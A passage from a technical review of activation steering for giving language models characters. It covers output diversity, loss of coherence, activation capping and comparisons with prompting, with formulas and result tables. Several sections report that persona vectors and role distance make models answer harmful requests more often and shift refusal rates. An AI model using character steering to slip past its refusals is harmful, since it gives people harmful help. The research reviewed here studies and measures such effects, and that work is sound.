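Conversely, if a model already opens 69% of its responses with one of the ten words, a vector that lowers that word's logit by 3 makes all ten equally likely. Steering could therefore increase variety at low strengths, by weakening a dominant pattern, and reduce it at higher strengths, by creating a new one.

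That may help explain a result that seems to contradict OLMo's. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports using steering to generate text in languages with little training data. With no examples in the prompt, steering generally made the output more diverse in wording and meaning, especially in smaller models. With examples in the prompt, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and steering deeper layers for quality sometimes reduced diversity, particularly in Gemma 2 27B.

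Neither experiment isolates how much a single character's responses vary. OLMo answered 100 different prompts, so the loss of variety means that its answers to different questions became more alike. A direct test would be to steer a model toward a pirate character, ask it the same question 100 times at several steering strengths, and compare the answers with those of a model prompted to play a pirate.

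### Steering parallel samples apart

Steering every sample in the same direction may make the outputs alike, and one remedy is to steer each sample in a different direction. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) argues that fixed vectors confine a model to narrow kinds of output, and instead computes several vectors at once. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, January 2026) describes a related method, STARS, that computes new vectors at every token.

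STARS generates N responses to one prompt in parallel. At each token, it collects their activations, h₁ … h_N, from the attention heads of one layer. It then looks for N vectors, v₁ … v_N, that spread the activations as far as possible. With the activations as the columns of a matrix H and the vectors as the columns of V, the problem is to maximise

det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = cI

The square root of this determinant is the volume of the shape that the steered activations span, which for two responses is the area of a parallelogram. The condition requires the vectors to be at right angles to one another and have the same length, √c. The method is named after the Stiefel manifold, the set of all such matrices V.

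An invented example with two responses and three numbers shows the difference from ordinary steering.

| Vectors added | Resulting activations | Distance apart | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 3) to both | (4, 0, 3) and (4, 1, 3) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 3) to one, (0, 3, 0) to the other | (4, 0, 3) and (4, 4, 0) | 5 | 23.3 |

Finding the best vectors at every token would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues use a one-step approximation, which added at most about two seconds per question.

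The first STARS experiment involved writing software tests, where variety helps because different tests run different lines of a program. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B wrote 20 tests for each program. Together the tests covered 5.4% of the program's lines with ordinary sampling and 34.8% with STARS. The share of tests with valid syntax fell from 89.9% to 79.8% with STARS.

Most of that gain came from STARS helping Gemma find a working test for more programs, rather than from tests that complemented each other. Gemma rarely wrote a test that ran at all. With STARS, a single test per program already scored 33.8%, and the other tests added only about one point. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are better evidence of useful variety. Coverage rose from 60.0% to 91.1%, and going from one test to all 20 added 8.9 points instead of 2.8. Valid syntax also became far more common, so steering does not always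 make output less correct.

The other task, proposing scientific ideas, is closer to creative writing. Qwen2.5-3B wrote four ideas for each keyword, and a judge scored how much they differed, out of 10. The effect of STARS depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature of 0.2, STARS raised the score from 2.68 to 5.09. Originality stayed the same, and feasibility and clarity fell by less than 0.1. But raising the temperature to 1.0 without steering gave a score of 5.42, with similar quality. STARS added only 0.39 points at that temperature.

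Coordination between samples seems to matter. In a separate run at the low temperature with a weaker setting of STARS, random vectors raised the score for ideas from 2.61 to 3.27, while STARS raised it to 3.89. It also matters where the steering is applied. When Zhu and colleagues applied the stronger setting to the residual stream, where most persona vectors act, Gemma's coverage fell to almost zero.

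The main limitation of STARS for characters is that nobody chooses the directions, so nothing keeps the character fixed while the wording changes. Given a pirate, STARS might produce four different pirate greetings, or it might turn one of the four speakers into a different character. Preventing the new vectors from pointing along the character's trait vector might help protect it, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's results suggest that other directions can also change the trait.

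### Restoring layers from the base model

Base models are usually more varied than their tuned versions, so another remedy is to undo some of the post-training. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (February 2026), Zhang, Wang and Soh reset one block of adjacent layers in a tuned model to the weights of its base version and leave the other layers tuned. This involves no training or steering, and the resulting model runs at the same speed.

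To choose the block, they ask for random digits and letters, such as an integer from 0 to 5. For each candidate block, they measure how much probability the model gives to valid answers and how evenly it spreads that probability. If p(x) is the probability of x among the valid answers, the spread is the entropy

D = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

A model that always outputs 3 has an entropy of 0, while one that outputs all six digits equally often has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79. The researchers chose the block of layers with the highest entropy among those that kept at least 90% of the tuned model's probability on valid answers. These were layers 12 to 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B.

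Restoring the chosen blocks of layers also made jokes, poems and stories more varied. Across 32 responses per prompt from each model, diversity of meaning rose by 42.5% on average, while the judge's quality score fell by 2.1%. Averaging the base and tuned weights throughout the model raised diversity by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Qwen's diversity scores for stories match those for poems to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error, but a plausible correction would barely change the average.

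In the printed examples, the tuned Llama began all three of its stories with a curious girl called Luna in a village or small town. The restored version opened one story with a mysterious stranger, another with a sea captain and a third with a girl called Emily. The tuned model also told the same joke about Pavlov and Schrödinger three times, while the restored one told three different jokes. All three of those jokes were familiar, so the output was more varied but not necessarily more original.

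The effect was larger for questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. The next table shows what percentage of the possible answers each model gave at least once in 128 attempts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, temperature 1.0 | 20.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Tuned, temperature 1.5 | 32.9% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Restored layers, temperature 1.0 | 46.1% | 22.6% | 30.7% |

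At a temperature of 1.0, the share of correct answers fell by only 1.8% on average. Raising the temperature did not give the tuned models as much variety as restoring layers did. This result is stronger than the STARS result on ideas, where a higher temperature was enough. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model instead had almost no effect, and restoring the last layers reduced Qwen's correct answers from 99.9% to 69.5%.

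Zhang and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not test assigned characters. Their method also requires access to both sets of weights. Replacing Luna with a sea captain increases the number of characters, but the experiments do not show whether a restored model would keep playing the captain for twenty turns or give him new things to say. The base version defaults to the Assistant less strongly, so restoring some of its layers might also weaken the assistant bias in simulated users. One simple test would be to give a restored model the maths student's profile and compare the result with the steered and prompted students.

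The method also provides limited evidence about whether post-training keeps or overwrites other characters. The researchers restored variety by replacing the tuned layers with the original ones, so the variety may have come from material that the tuned layers no longer contained. A steering vector, by contrast, has to work with the tuned layers.

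## Loss of coherence and other side effects

Steering strong enough to produce a character often also damages the text. The character may repeat itself, ignore the question or fail at tasks the unsteered model could do. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered answers scored far lower for coherence than prompted ones. Newer methods avoid some of this damage, but researchers have mostly tested them on single traits or topics rather than whole characters.

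### Coherence, relevance and capability

Researchers measure the damage to coherence, relevance and capability. Coherence is how well the text makes sense, apart from the trait it shows. Relevance is whether it addresses the prompt. Capability is what the model can still do, such as solving maths problems or recalling facts. If a user asks a model steered to play a pirate how to bake bread, a fluent story about a storm at sea is coherent but irrelevant. A reply that keeps repeating the word "flour" is on the subject but incoherent. A clear recipe that says to bake the loaf for nine hours suggests a loss of capability.

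A capability test can miss a collapse in coherence. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six traits, including humour and chronic helplessness. For every trait except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of normal, even at steering strengths where the models' prose had become incoherent.

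Answer length may explain the difference. Suppose steering raises the chance of a badly wrong token from 0.1% to 1%. A one-letter answer still has no such error 99% of the time, but the chance that a 256-token reply contains at least one rises from 23% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶) to 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶).

Perplexity was not a reliable warning either. Izawa and colleagues measured it by having the unsteered model predict the steered text, and repetitive text can be easy to predict. Automatic checks for repetition can also miss it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a detector of word loops flagged 31% of responses at one setting, although their vocabulary was almost as varied as normal. At another setting it flagged none, but the text reused phrases so often that its vocabulary was only 35% as varied as normal.

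An LLM judge can detect both faults, but its scores depend on its instructions. Izawa and colleagues' judge also marked down invented facts as incoherent, so a model steered towards hallucination would lose points even if it wrote fluently.

### How a constant push can break text

Coherence can fall steeply as steering strength rises. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at sixteen layers while it answered 313 prompts. At a strength of 1, 100% of responses scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. That share fell to 20% at a strength of 3 and 1.3% at 5.

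The usual explanation for the loss of coherence has three steps. Steering moves activations outside their normal range, so the later layers process them badly. The model then gives distorted probabilities for the next token, and the program samples tokens that make little sense. Those tokens become part of the text the model continues, which leads to more mistakes.

The claim that activations leave their usual range is mostly conjecture. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop it furthest in *Why Steering Works*. They compute how likely the model is to write each of two prepared answers to a question, one showing a trait and the other showing its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the trait, and their sum measures its ability to give a valid answer, which the paper calls utility.

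In an invented example, the unsteered model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.2, so their ratio is 1 and the utility, their sum, is 0.4. Steering changes the probabilities to 0.19 and 0.01, which raises the ratio to 19 but halves the utility to 0.2. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in two models. As steering strength rose, preference for the trait increased and then levelled off, while utility fell from a peak near zero strength.

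They attribute the fall in utility to the distance between the steered activations and the region where activations normally lie. Formulas based on this idea fit their curves well. However, the explanation rests on a stated assumption that later layers work worse as the distance grows, and other formulas with a peak near zero might fit equally well. Their measure of utility also falls if the model comes to prefer a third answer that is just as valid, which a model playing a character could easily do.

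Some indirect evidence supports this idea. In *Steering at the Source*, adding an extreme trait made coherence collapse at lower strengths than subtracting one did. This makes sense if models write neutral text often and extreme text rarely. The size of the added vector also seems to matter. *Creative Collision* (2026) reports steering towards the personas of film directors. An equal blend of two directors' vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.29, was √((1 + 0.29)/2), or 0.80, times as long as either one. At high strengths, blends produced text with lower perplexity than a single director's vector did.

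There is better evidence that earlier text affects later tokens. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards subjects unrelated to the question. Text the model wrote under steering from the beginning scored 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an opening on the right subject, written without steering, the continuation scored 30.4 under the same steering. Because the good opening made the model more resistant, bad text earlier in a response probably lowers its resistance.

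Once a text contains bad passages, it is hard to get a good continuation by steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) compares ways of continuing such texts. Constant steering improved recovery by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Using a probe to detect bad continuations and regenerating them improved it by 14.6 points. Recovery was hardest when the earlier passages were incoherent. In those cases, the probe method improved it by only 5.3 points.

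Errors might also build up in the activations the model stores for earlier tokens. *COLD-Steer* (2026) reports that steering every generated token in Llama 2 7B often worked worse than steering the prompt alone. The researchers believe small errors in the vector compound, but did not test this.

*VERS* (2026) tested this directly and found little sign of such a build-up. The researchers steered a reasoning model at breaks in its answer, which removed 99% of its detected expressions of doubt. They then ran the same text through the model with and without steering. Right after a steered break, steering changed the next token's probability by a median factor of 793. At other tokens, steering could act only through the stored activations, and the probabilities barely changed. But only about 1% of tokens followed a steered break, whereas persona steering usually shifts every token. When Beckmann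 and Butlin shifted the stored activations of all a model's past replies, the model changed how it described itself.

### Models that notice and correct themselves

A large model sometimes abandons a steered answer and starts again, even though the steering continues. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability while being steered with an SAE feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" Its second attempt was much better, though it still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

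McKenzie and colleagues gave the model 38 requests for explanations while steering it with many unrelated features. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

The model may detect that it has gone off topic just from the text it has already written. Without steering, the same model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases when given the off-topic openings, and improved in about 95% of those. With steering, it restarted in 2–3% of cases and improved in about 50% of those. Steering therefore seems to make it harder for the model to detect the problem and to recover from it.

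McKenzie and colleagues argue that something more than the text must help the model stay on topic after a restart. Its text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when it continued a supplied opening. However, this comparison favours restarts because they counted an episode only if the later attempt improved, but did not select the other continuations for success.

The restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when the model was instructed to stop and return to the topic whenever it detected that it was straying. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

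A character vector may cause fewer restarts than these features did, since a sarcastic answer can still address the question. But if a model steered toward a villain does break off to apologise, the cause may be this kind of self-correction rather than a weak vector.

Some models can also report that they are being steered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open models detected injected vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms, and that the ability comes from post-training. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the best of seven models fine-tuned to detect steering detected 95.5% of injected vectors, but the training made the models easier to steer.

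### Steering with a cleaner vector

If the size and direction of the steering vector cause the damage, a vector with fewer unwanted components should do less harm. Izawa and colleagues looked for such a vector in the attention heads. For each head, they measured how closely its contribution to a trait aligned with that of the full attention layer. The same three heads stood out for all six traits, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They named these "style modulation heads" and steered only their outputs.

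To compare methods, they calculated the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives three of the results for adding a trait.

| Trait and model | Residual stream, end of layer | Residual stream, after attention | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Qwen | 17.8 | 29.6 | 60.7 |
| Helplessness, Llama | 40.4 | 45.6 | 53.8 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 26.4 | 56.3 | 38.5 |

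Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Half of these tests added a trait, and the other half suppressed one that the prompt had asked for. On Llama, steering the heads was best in only three of the six tests that added a trait. The three exceptions all involved adding evil, sycophancy or hallucination, so the method might not help a writer who wants a villain.

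Izawa and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering amplifies noise in the residual stream, which carries information from every earlier layer. They call this a hypothesis, and the algebra suggests a different explanation. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix, W, before it joins the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector c to the output therefore adds the fixed vector cW to the stream:

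(o + c)W = oW + cW

Steering the heads still steers the residual stream, but with a different vector. Adding a vector does not amplify what is already there. The usual trait vector probably contains more unwanted components, and using only the part that comes from three heads leaves some of them out. The method may also become more complicated in larger models, since Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

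Another approach treats some directions as more harmful to disturb than others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method called COAST, which uses the normal variation in activations to estimate how harmful each direction is to disturb. It then looks for the least disruptive change that moves the activation far enough towards the target without altering its length.

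### Pushing only where it is needed

A constant push also affects tokens that already show the trait. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid this by checking each activation before changing it. Let v be a trait direction of length 1, so that ρ = h · v is the activation's position along it. A classifier sets a threshold, m, between text with and without the trait. Activations at or above m stay as they are. Below m, one method moves the activation to a target position, s:

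h ← h + (s − ρ)v

The other method reflects it across the threshold:

h ← h + 2(m − ρ)v

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the target is 5. The table compares the two methods with a constant push of 3.

| Position before steering | Constant push | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The constant push leaves the first activation short of the threshold and moves the last one further than necessary. Reflection changes an activation just below the threshold only slightly.

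Herbster and colleagues found that all three of these methods restored honesty and compassion in models prompted to be dishonest or dismissive. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B's coherence declined under the constant push but held steady under the other two methods. The constant push also caused the most repetition and lowered scores on all three capability tests.

Reflection preserved capability best. Moving activations to a target did nearly as well, except when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations for ordinary prompts lay near or below the threshold, so the method kept intervening on text that needed no correction. The same problem could be worse for a non-assistant character. The Assistant is normally honest and compassionate, but most of a tuned model's text would fall below a threshold for villainy, at least until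 the model was well into the role.

Researchers can also choose a different steering strength for each input. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had models rewrite posts in another author's style. Their program raises the strength until the output starts to repeat itself or fails to end, then lowers it. Within the usable range, it searches for a high strength that does not distort the next-token probabilities too much.

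With a fixed strength, similarity to the target style peaked at about 0.5, after which the rewritten posts quickly lost their original meaning. The search matched the best style score, 0.48, while similarity of meaning stayed at 0.69. No fixed strength did as well on both. The search must generate several versions of each answer, which would slow down a live conversation. Its repetition check looks for immediately repeated passages, so it could miss the scattered reuse of phrases described in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*.

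### Activation capping

Activation capping also intervenes only when an activation crosses a limit. Lu and colleagues designed it to keep a model near the Assistant. With v now the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ the lowest position allowed along it, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (1, 4, 2) has a position of 1 along v, so the minimum is −2 and the rule changes the activation to (3, 4, 2). An activation of (5, 4, 2) is already above the limit, so the minimum is 0 and the rule leaves it unchanged. The rule is equivalent to Herbster and colleagues' target method with the threshold and the target at the same position.

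Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 responses, some from the Assistant and others in character, which is close to the Assistant's average position. To get a useful effect, they had to cap several layers at once (eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B's 80). Capping cut harmful answers to attempts at role-based misuse by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using these same measures, so results on new tests may be somewhat worse.

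Replacing min with max turns the lower limit into an upper one. In the example, (5, 4, 2) becomes (3, 4, 2), while (1, 4, 2) stays the same. Lu and colleagues mention this version only in a footnote, but it is the one that would suit a novelist. It would take effect when the model began to return to the Assistant, as Qwen did when it was playing an inside-information broker and a user asked practical questions. It might also degrade the text less than constant steering, which can move a model so far from the Assistant that it writes in the mystical voice. Like steering along the axis, however, it would not determine which character the model adopts.

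### Harmful answers and refusals

A coherent character can still behave in ways its creator did not intend. Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations by giving a model one of the 275 roles and asking an unrelated question, then continued each conversation with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

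Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also matters, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. A limit on distance would therefore restrict harmless characters along with harmful ones.

Trait vectors can also affect refusals, even when neither the trait nor the text suggests they would. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds a trait vector while a model trains on examples of an unwanted trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Developers then remove the vector before using the model. The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests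 that the model fulfilled.

| Model | Attack success, no vector in training | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector changed refusals more than hallucination. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so the usual checks would have missed the change in refusals. The vector made the models safer in this case, but perhaps only by undoing damage from the training examples. Without a vector, training on sycophantic examples gave much lower attack success, between 8% and 48%.

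Safety tests of the sycophancy vector gave conflicting results. In Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe prompts in another test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of these small changes may be chance. They also did not measure refusals while the vector was active during a conversation, which is how someone would normally elicit a character. Their results are still a good reason to test refusals separately, even when a steered character writes well.

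### The broadest test of side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive comparison so far. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The targets were up to 500 concepts from a list of SAE features, rather than characters. Eleven of the measures track side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, social bias and refusals.

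Stronger expression of a concept generally came with more side effects. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a detailed prompt also did more damage overall. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, uses trained directions at every layer and varies the steering strength by token. In the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened the eleven measures of side effects by an average of 12% of their ranges.

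Yang and colleagues also tested how side effects change in languages other than English. The next table gives results for the 2B model, all on scales from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained: English / other | Relevance lost: English / other | Fluency lost: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
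| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Detailed prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The separate columns show why one quality score is not enough. A-PSR's output was fluent but often strayed from the question. Difference of means, the usual way to make a persona vector, expressed the concept as well in other languages as in English, but it lowered relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A vector made from English text may therefore need a lower strength in Korean, even if it expresses the character well.

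These figures may understate how well the difference of means can work. Yang and colleagues applied it at layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. Feng and colleagues' comparison of layers suggests that using a fixed layer can make a good vector look poor.

Weak steering toward certain concepts even raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU slightly, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance had helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too. The concept itself therefore seems to affect how well the model answers, so the model may retain more of its ability when playing one character than another, even at the same steering strength.

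## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A system prompt that asks for a sarcastic or villainous character often produces one, and so does fine-tuning on examples. Steering is worth the extra trouble only if it does something these methods can't, or does the same thing better. Prompting did better in most direct comparisons in 2025. In 2026, researchers narrowed the gap, and in some tests steering beat prompting, largely because they made better vectors and chose their strength more carefully.

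### Early results in favour of prompting

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which tested prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The target concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from descriptions of SAE features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept in the answer. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that did best on half of the test questions, and scored it on the other half.

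A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the question (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model can't do well by talking about the bridge and ignoring the question. The table averages the results over the two layers.

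| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Best of three fine-tuning methods | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vector trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but the difference of means, the usual method for computing a persona vector, did not improve. Its vectors still clearly represented the concepts. When Wu and colleagues used them to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, the vectors ranked about 94% of such pairs correctly, slightly more than prompting did.

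However, the benchmark put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, and Gemma, answering different questions, wrote the ones that didn't. Subtracting the averages therefore also captures differences between the two models' writing. The usual procedure for persona vectors avoids this because one model answers the same questions in and out of character.

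*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, October 2025) covers emotions and the Big Five traits rather than concepts. The table gives some of its results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether each open-ended answer showed the intended emotion and rated the text from 1 to 5.

| Method | Answers showing the emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
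| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Strong probe vectors at all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Steering with the strong vectors produced text expressing the emotions more often than any prompt did, but it ruined the writing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such cases as failures and conclude that prompting is the most effective method overall. Human ratings of a sample of the outputs put the methods in much the same order.

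Steering had a clear advantage over prompting in controlling intensity. Changing the requested intensity from medium to high in the prompt without examples raised the share of answers with the right emotion only from 74.6% to 77.5%. Increasing the strength of one vector from 3 to 5 raised it from 50.3% to 74.5%, with some loss of fluency. A writer who wants a slightly gloomy character may therefore find it easier to adjust a vector's strength than to reword a prompt.

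Steering also did better for extraversion than the overall conclusion suggests. Vectors in a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on a test with everyday scenarios and on a writing-style classifier. The prompt with examples pushed nearly every scenario answer to the maximum score, so the answers varied little. Fine-tuned models did well on a personality questionnaire but poorly on the other two tests, so fine-tuning had changed their self-descriptions more than their behaviour.

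Some side effects depended little on the method. Making Llama joyful, with either a vector or a prompt, made it easier to persuade to give harmful answers. Replacing a vector with a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a character will keep the Assistant's safeguards.

### A wider search for the right strength

Blas and colleagues argued in April 2026 that earlier comparisons had not tested steering fairly, because they tried only a narrow range of strengths and measured strength in units that mean different things at different layers. Two of the three researchers on the 2026 paper had worked on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study.

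Their remedy for the units is to use the distance between the averages of the two sets of examples. Let μ⁺ be the average activation for statements that express a trait and μ⁻ the average for statements that express its opposite. Their vector is half the difference:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / 2

Adding v once to the midpoint between the two averages gives μ⁺, so a strength of 1 is one "centroid unit". In the earlier example with three numbers, the sarcastic average was (4, 1, 1) and the sincere one was (1, 1, 2), so v is (1.5, 0, −0.5), with a length of about 1.6. A push of length 5 is therefore about three centroid units. If all the activations in a layer were a hundred times larger, the same push would be only 0.03 units and would probably do nothing.

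For each layer, the researchers raised the steering strength in whole units until the text stopped being fluent, for example when average fluency fell below 95% of its normal level. They set no upper limit in advance. Using a large model as judge would be expensive for a search of this size, so small classifiers scored fluency and the trait. GPT-5.1 scored the final comparison.

That comparison used short scenarios. In one, you are walking home and see children throwing rocks at a dog that is tied up, and the question is what you would do. The researchers started each answer with "I would" and cut it off after 64 tokens. If s↑ is the average score from 1 to 5 when steering towards a trait, and s↓ the score when steering away from it, the overall measure is

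Φ = (1/5) Σ (s↑ + 6 − s↓)

where the sum runs over the Big Five traits. A perfect method scores 10.

Steering scored 3.6% to 16.4% higher than Personality Prompting, a standard method, in 11 of 14 models. These percentages understate the difference because a method with no effect would score 6 (s↑ and s↓ would be equal). For example, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8.5 with steering and 7.3 with prompting, so steering moved it nearly twice as far from 6. The three exceptions were all Gemma 3 models, including the 27B version, which scored 9.0 with prompting and 7.5 with steering.

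This result is good evidence against a general rule that prompts are stronger than vectors. It is weaker evidence about characters, because a 64-token answer gives steering little time to go wrong. The researchers also used steering to produce longer essays and stories that stayed fluent, but they had to adjust the steering strengths by hand.

The Big Five traits also suit a fixed vector, because they show in nearly every answer. More extreme expression of a trait also scores higher, so the winning settings produce the most anxious or agreeable speaker that passes the fluency check, and that speaker may be a caricature.

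Blas and colleagues also tuned steering more thoroughly than prompting. They searched every layer and many strengths for steering, but used one standard procedure for prompting. They did not test prompts with examples, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues had found the most effective. They also describe only one set of scenarios, which they used both to choose the steering settings and to compare the methods. The change of judge reduces this problem but does not remove it.

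It is also unclear whether a wider range of strengths explains the reversal. In the earlier study, stronger vectors already damaged the text, so trying higher strengths at the same layers would hardly have helped. Blas and colleagues also searched all the layers, used different examples and left the user's question unsteered, and any of these changes might have mattered more.

Blas and colleagues' results from combining prompting and steering may be more useful for building characters. The combination beat either method alone in 13 of 14 models, by 5.6% to 21.9% over prompting and 3.3% to 26.7% over steering. Since prompts were much better than vectors at portraying public figures in Bas and Novak's tests, it would be sensible to describe the character's life in the prompt and use a vector to adjust the character's manner. Blas and colleagues tested the combination only on single traits,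 with the prompt and the vector both targeting the same trait.

### Broad traits and exact wording

Researchers disagree about prompting partly because they ask the methods to produce different things. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark published in March 2026. Its targets cover personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of detail. For a personality target, the broad level might be autonomy, the middle level expressing autonomy through self-directed choices, and the narrowest using the word "self-authored".

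The table shows personality scores averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in AxBench, each score combines expression of the target, relevance and fluency, but here the maximum is 4. The trained vectors were trained with RePS, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
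| Prompt without examples | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference of means | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Trained vector | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

Steering with an ordinary difference of means did about as well as a plain prompt on the two broader levels and somewhat worse than a prompt with examples. It had no effect at the narrowest level. Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting is better overall, but much of its lead comes from the exact-wording targets.

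Averaging probably explains this failure, and it may also explain why vectors lose facts such as Marie Curie's birthplace. A required word that takes up one token of a 50-token answer keeps only a fiftieth of its effect in the average. This may also be partly why pirates were hard to produce with a vector, since "arr" fills only a few tokens even if it appears in every answer.

The type of concept tested also helps to explain the low scores in AxBench. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept descriptions often refer to particular words rather than abstract ideas, and the difference of means works poorly on such targets. In SteerEval, the difference of means worked at least as well on the broad personality targets in Gemma 2 9B as in the other two models, so Gemma itself was not the obstacle.

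A character's catchphrases therefore belong in the prompt, even if a vector supplies the temperament.

### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

Another way to improve steering is to copy what a successful prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a response under a prompt for a trait, then ran the same response through the model again without that prompt. The difference between the two activations at token t is the push that the prompt gave at that point:

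dₜ = hₜ(with prompt) − hₜ(without prompt)

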